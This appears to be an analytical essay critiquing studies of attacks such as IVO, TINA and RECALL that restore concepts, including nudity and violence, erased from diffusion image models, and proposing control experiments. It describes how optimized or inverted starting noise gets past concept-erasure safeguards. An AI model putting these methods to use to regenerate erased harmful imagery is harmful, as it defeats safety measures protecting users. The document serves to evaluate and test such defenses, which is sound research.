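IVO brought the erased concept back for about 94% of prompts on ESD models, but some of those successes may have little to do with knowledge left in the weights. The reference photograph may have supplied the image, one of many attempts may have succeeded by luck, or the detector may have made a mistake. The optimized noise may also contain a faint image that any good denoising network could complete. Control experiments remove these possible causes one at a time and measure how often the concept still comes back.

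### The reference image

In November, Li and colleagues removed parts of IVO one at a time and attacked the ESD models again. Each row below covers 480 attempts, with 80 prompts for each of six concepts.

| Version of IVO | Successes | Success rate | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 458 | 95.42% | 29.99 |
| Random noise instead of inverted photographs | 292 | 60.83% | 29.73 |
| No loss matching the original model's prompted prediction | 434 | 90.42% | 29.83 |
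| No semantic anchor | 446 | 92.92% | 29.97 |

Removing the photographs reduced the number of successes by 166. Removing either loss reduced it by at most 24, and the anchor accounted for only 12. Even that difference may be partly chance, since the full method had a different total, 452 successes, in the comparison of five attacks.

The table has no row with both losses removed. For that row, the erased model would start from the inverted photographs without optimizing them, and the result would show how much the gradient adds beyond the inverted photographs. This would need no new images, because the November protocol already generates one from each inverted photograph before the first update.

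In May, Li and colleagues came close to this test by using an erased model as its own guide, which leaves almost nothing to optimize. Besides its 98% on ESD, IVO succeeded on 98% of prompts for UCE and 84% for AdvUnlearn, compared with 100% on both when the original model was the guide. The optimization may therefore have helped on AdvUnlearn, but the photographs seem to account for most of the success on all three.

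The May version also varied what the starting photograph showed:

| Starting noise | Success, nudity | Success, violence |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 68.0% | 46.7% |
| Inverted harmless photograph | 62.0% | 51.1% |
| Inverted photograph showing nudity | 84.0% | 55.6% |
| Inverted photograph showing violence | 74.0% | 66.7% |

For each concept, photographs of that concept worked best. A harmless photograph worked about as well as random noise, so the benefit comes from what the photograph shows, not from inversion itself. The rates are consistent with 50 prompts for nudity and 45 for violence, which would mean that the best photographs succeeded on eight or nine more prompts than random noise. That difference suggests a benefit, but the samples are too small to measure it precisely.

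In another May test, IVO succeeded on 86% of nudity prompts that left out the erased concept, compared with 98% of prompts that included it. If the prompt doesn't ask for the concept, the noise probably supplied it, although a prompt can imply the concept without naming it.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that IVO relies on reference images and write that its performance degrades slightly when these images are missing or unsuitable, but the drop in November was 35 points.

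#### Resemblance to the photographs

Li and colleagues also checked whether IVO copies its reference photographs. They used DINOv2, a network that turns images into feature vectors, to measure how similar each output was to its photograph. For comparison, they also measured images that the original model made from random noise with an empty prompt, and images that it made from the inverted photographs with the usual prompts. IVO's outputs resembled the photographs more than the images from random noise did, but fewer of them were highly similar than among the images from inverted photographs. Their similarity scores did not cluster near 1, so IVO does not reproduce whole photographs.

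The optimization copies less than a whole photograph, but the test can't show how much less. Its baseline is images made from an empty prompt, which can show anything. Even two unrelated pictures of parachutes would be more alike than a picture of a parachute and one of a random scene. A better baseline would be images that the original model made from random noise with the parachute prompts.

In the May version, IVO's outputs resembled the references less than the original model's outputs from the same inverted noise did. But this comparison changes both the model and the noise, so the erasure could explain the lower similarity. Comparing IVO with the erased model run from the inverted noise before optimization would be more informative. One could also check whether the parachute's outline and position match those in the photograph, which a whole-image similarity score may miss.

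### Retries

Because the November protocol gives IVO 30 candidate images per prompt, the obvious baseline is 30 ordinary images from new seeds, but the paper doesn't include it. The formula for repeated attempts gives an estimate from ESD's leak rates:

| Concept | Leak rate per image | At least one success in 5 | At least one success in 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 31.5% | 84.9% | 100.0% |
| Church | 27.0% | 79.3% | 100.0% |
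| Van Gogh style | 10.0% | 41.0% | 95.8% |
| Parachute | 10.0% | 41.0% | 95.8% |
| Tench | 5.5% | 24.6% | 81.7% |
| Garbage truck | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mean | 14.0% | 45% | 79% |

IVO reached 60.83% from random noise. On this estimate, trying about ten new seeds would have done as well, and trying 30 would have done considerably better.

Li and colleagues do not explain how they drew the random starts. If they replaced the five photographs with five random arrays, those arrays should have succeeded on about 45% of prompts before any updates. The 25 images produced by gradient updates would then have added about 16 points, less than 25 more random draws would have added.

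The estimate assumes independent images and equal leak rates across prompts, and unequal rates would make it too high. If half of each concept's prompts never leaked and the other half leaked twice as often as the average, 30 seeds would succeed on only 41% of prompts. The estimate may be too low for the garbage truck, because no leaks in 200 images is consistent with a true rate of up to about 1.5%. That rate would raise the mean for 30 seeds from 79% to 85%.

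IVO's 60.83% is well within this range, so it is not evidence that following the gradient works better than trying new seeds. The full method's 95.42% is above the range, but that version also used the photographs.

The IVO ablation gives only the average over all six concepts. Results for each concept would help show what the gradient contributes, even without a new experiment. Seed search should nearly always bring back nudity and churches on the ESD models, so success on those concepts is weak evidence that the gradient helps. But seed search should rarely bring back a garbage truck, so it would be good evidence for the gradient if IVO often brought one back from random noise.

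A decisive experiment would make 30 images per prompt in each of these conditions, with the same prompts and detectors:

- 30 new random arrays, with no updates
- five random arrays, each followed by five gradient updates
- five random arrays, each followed by five random changes of the same size as the gradient updates
- five inverted photographs, each followed by five gradient updates
- five inverted photographs, each followed by five random changes of that size

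Comparing the first two conditions would show whether following the gradient works better than searching over seeds. The random changes would show whether the direction of the updates matters, or whether any small change helps by giving the detector another chance to find the concept. Each condition needs 14,400 images, the same number as one row of the existing ablation if that ablation followed the standard protocol.

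### The detector

IVO's losses don't involve the detector, but its choice among 30 candidates does, so a rare false detection gets 30 chances to occur.

Li and colleagues recognize that an attack can achieve a high success rate by fooling the detector, so their formal goal for an attack limits how far the image may depart from the prompt. But their success rates count every detection, even if the image exceeds that limit, and they report CLIP scores separately as averages.

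The problem is probably worst for Van Gogh's style. Xiang and colleagues note that the usual artist classifier has 129 classes, and the November test counts an image as a success if Van Gogh is anywhere in the classifier's top ten. A classifier that ranked the artists at random would place him there for 7.8% of images (10/129). With 30 independent images per prompt, 91% of prompts would have at least one success.

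The real classifier does not rank artists at random, and the 30 candidates are not independent. Still, the November leak rates for Van Gogh's style on ESD, AdvUnlearn and STEREO were all close to 7.8%, so these models may not have produced the style at all. A stricter cutoff would help, as would human raters, who rejected most of plain gradient descent's apparent successes in the SAGE study.

#### What counts as nudity

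NudeNet detects individual body parts, and the researcher chooses which ones count as nudity. The May version lists six labels for chests, buttocks and genitals. The November version adds exposed feet, bellies and armpits, so an image of a clothed person in sandals can also count.

Because of this change, nudity results from the two versions are not comparable. The wider list also raises leak rates, so retries should succeed more often. It may also favour IVO over Ring-A-Bell and P4D in the November study, even though the same detector scored every attack. IVO keeps the original prompt and starts from a photograph of the concept, so its images will usually contain a person. Ring-A-Bell and P4D often produced images that matched the prompt poorly, and some of these may have contained nobody. Nudity is one of six concepts in the November averages, so it can change them by at most 17 points.

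However, both versions report the same nudity leak rates for FMN (74.0%) and STEREO (12.5%). Counting three more body parts should have changed at least one of these rates. Both versions probably used the same count, in which case one of the published lists does not match what Li and colleagues counted.

A negative control would measure false detections directly. A tester could run the full protocol with photographs and prompts of another object, such as a kite, and record how often the parachute detector registers a success. The rate over 30 candidates matters more than the rate for a single image.

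### Information carried by the noise

Inversion experiments with an empty prompt provide the clearest evidence that starting noise can carry a concept. *M-ErasureBench* (Weng, Liao and colleagues, 2025) tested ten simple categories, such as airplanes, on models erased with ESD, UCE and Receler. When the prompt named the concept, ESD models still produced it in 26.5% of images and UCE models in 18.5%. The rate exceeded 90% for methods without adversarial training when the erased model inverted an image of the concept into noise and then sampled from that noise, both with an empty prompt.

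An empty prompt doesn't specify an airplane, and random noise would rarely produce one, so the starting noise must have determined the subject of the image, although the weights may have helped to render it. Weng and colleagues also removed some of this information by locating the part of the latent associated with the concept and replacing it with fresh noise during sampling, which lowered the rate by up to 40%.

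Even a perfect reconstruction is weak evidence that the model still contains the erased concept. With small enough steps, deterministic DDIM follows a differential equation, and for any reasonably smooth network that equation connects each finished latent to exactly one starting point. Every picture therefore has a starting noise, even if the network has learned nothing. A better test is whether ordinary random noise is likely to produce pictures of the concept.

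#### A network that has learned nothing

In March 2026, Xiang and colleagues described regenerating a concept from inverted noise as "definitive proof" that the visual knowledge persists. By August they had tested this on a denoising network with random weights. Xiang and colleagues inverted 50 images in Van Gogh's style and 50 of Taylor Swift on this network, then ran it forward from the resulting noises. Detectors found the target concept in the following share of outputs:

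| Inversion method | Van Gogh style | Taylor Swift |
|---|---|---|
| Standard inversion | 48% | 86% |
| TINA, the March method | 60% | 88% |
| TINA with a noisier start | 28% | 60% |
| TINA+ | 0% | 0% |

The network contained no information about either subject, so every success in the table is a false positive. TINA produced more false positives than standard inversion because its more accurate inversion gives a better copy of the input image.

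A simple case suggests how this happens. If an untrained network predicts almost no noise, $\epsilon_\theta \approx 0$, each inversion step only shrinks the latent. The result is

$$z_T \approx \sqrt{\alpha_T}\; z_0$$

a copy of the picture's latent about 15 times fainter. Sampling then multiplies it by 15 and returns the picture. This "noise" has a length of at most about 9 if the latent's own length is no more than 128. Xiang and colleagues did observe a severe drop in length on the random network, and they designed TINA+ to prevent it.

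TINA+ compares the squared length of each latent with the value expected if someone had added ordinary noise to $z_0$:

$$m_t = \alpha_t \lVert z_0 \rVert^2 + (1-\alpha_t)\,d, \qquad r_t = \frac{\lVert z_t \rVert^2 - m_t}{s_t}$$

Here $d = 16{,}384$ and $s_t$ is the standard deviation of the squared length. The penalty is $\max(0,\,-r_t-10)^2$, so it applies only when the latent's squared length is more than ten standard deviations too small. For the starting noise, that means a length below about 120. TINA+ also skips the first tenth of inversion, where the steps are unstable, by adding random noise to $z_0$. This change alone removed only some of the false successes (third row of the table).

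The control is valuable, but it rules out only one way of hiding a picture in the starting noise. A network that barely removes noise is unlikely to make a clean picture from full-length noise, so the penalty almost guarantees that it fails. An erased model, however, removes noise very well, so it might turn a faint picture mixed with ordinary noise into a clear one.

RECALL's reference images are so faint in the starting noise that the noise's length stays near 128, so the penalty in TINA+ would not detect them. Yet adding a reference image alone was usually enough to generate an image in which a parachute was detected.

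With the penalty in place, TINA+ still brought back parachutes on eight kinds of erased model. Its success rate ranged from 80% of attempts for STEREO, one of the strongest erasure methods, to 94% for FMN, a weak one. The rates may be similar because the knowledge survived almost equally in all of the models. But a test that mostly measures how well a model can copy a picture would also give similar rates.

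Xiang and colleagues also looked at activations inside ESD models. The noises for four concepts looked thoroughly mixed in a t-SNE plot, while the activations they produced formed a separate cluster for each concept. The researchers consider this consistent with the noise activating knowledge that remained in the models. But each concept had its own erased model, so the clusters could reflect differences between the models' weights. Running all the noises through one model would settle this.

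#### How likely the recovered noises are

Rusanovsky and colleagues tried to address the problem by measuring how likely the noises were. The negative logarithm of the likelihood is

$$-\log p(z_T) = \frac d2 \log 2\pi + \frac12 \lVert z_T \rVert^2$$

so it depends only on length. They compared these values with those of random draws, and did the same for noises inverted from ordinary photographs. Their measure is the first distance divided by the second. A value of 1 means that the concept's noises are as close to random draws as those from ordinary photographs, and a high value would suggest that erasure had made the concept less likely.

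The ratio was 2.43 on ESD and 2.17 on the original model for parachutes, 1.77 and 1.76 for Van Gogh's style, and 0.42 and 0.52 for the tench. It therefore depends mainly on the kind of picture and hardly on erasure. When Rusanovsky and colleagues looked for several different noises for each Van Gogh picture, the ratio rose to 6.57 on ESD and 4.89 on the original model. "About as likely as ordinary ones" therefore fits many results but not all, and "ordinary" here means inverted photographs, whose likelihoods also differed from those of random draws.

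Erasure had just as little effect on the quality of the reconstructions. For the tench, it was 31.41 decibels on the original model and on all seven erased models. These results would look the same if inversion could reconstruct any photograph with any good denoising network.

A partial control was to cut a picture of a church into small squares, shuffle them and invert the result on a model that had churches erased. The noise for the original picture had a negative log-likelihood of about 23,050, which corresponds to a length of 126.4. For the shuffled picture it was about 23,890, or a length of 132.9, and the reconstruction was poor. The measure can therefore separate a very unnatural picture from a natural one. But a picture of a parachute is also natural, and a model could handle its cloth, ropes and sky well even if the concept of a parachute had been erased.

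The likelihood of the noise is also only part of the probability that a model draws a picture. In the limit of small steps, the full formula is

$$p(z_0) = \frac{p(z_T)}{\lvert \det(\partial z_0 / \partial z_T) \rvert}$$

The denominator measures how much the sampler stretches or compresses the space around the noise. If the sampler compresses a large region of ordinary noise into similar pictures, those pictures are common. Rusanovsky and colleagues measured only the numerator, which is the likelihood of the noise. The denominator is hard to compute for 16,384 dimensions, but without it we can't conclude that a picture is likely just because its noise is.

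### A model that never learned the concept

The best control would be a model that never saw the concept in training but draws everything else as well as the erased model does. It would remove noise equally well and could make equal use of a faint outline in the starting noise, but it would have no knowledge of the concept to recover. Researchers would run the attack on both models with the same photographs, number of attempts and detector. The success rate on the control would show how often the attack works without any such knowledge, and only the excess on the erased model would count as evidence that something survived erasure.

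Isolating what the optimization itself contributes requires a model that draws well but never learned the concept. This excludes the random network, which draws nothing well, and the original model, which knows the concept. F Lite, which never learned nudity, comes much closer. IVO failed to produce nudity on it, but inversion or optimization may have worked badly on its different architecture. To rule this out, the same attack would have to restore a concept that F Lite had learned and someone had then erased.

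The experiment would be practical with a small model. A researcher could train one image generator on ImageNet and another on the same data without parachutes, then erase parachutes from the first and attack both with IVO. Both attacks would need the first model's predictions from before the erasure as a guide. The experiment would therefore also test whether noise optimized with those predictions can make the second model draw a parachute, even though it was never trained on one.

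A version that needs no training would take less compute. The tester could choose an object designed after Stable Diffusion's training data was collected, and optimize the unmodified model's starting noise to produce it. Wallace and colleagues did something similar with a photograph of one particular dog, but the training data certainly included other dogs. A new object with an unfamiliar shape would be a stricter test, though it would also need a new detector.
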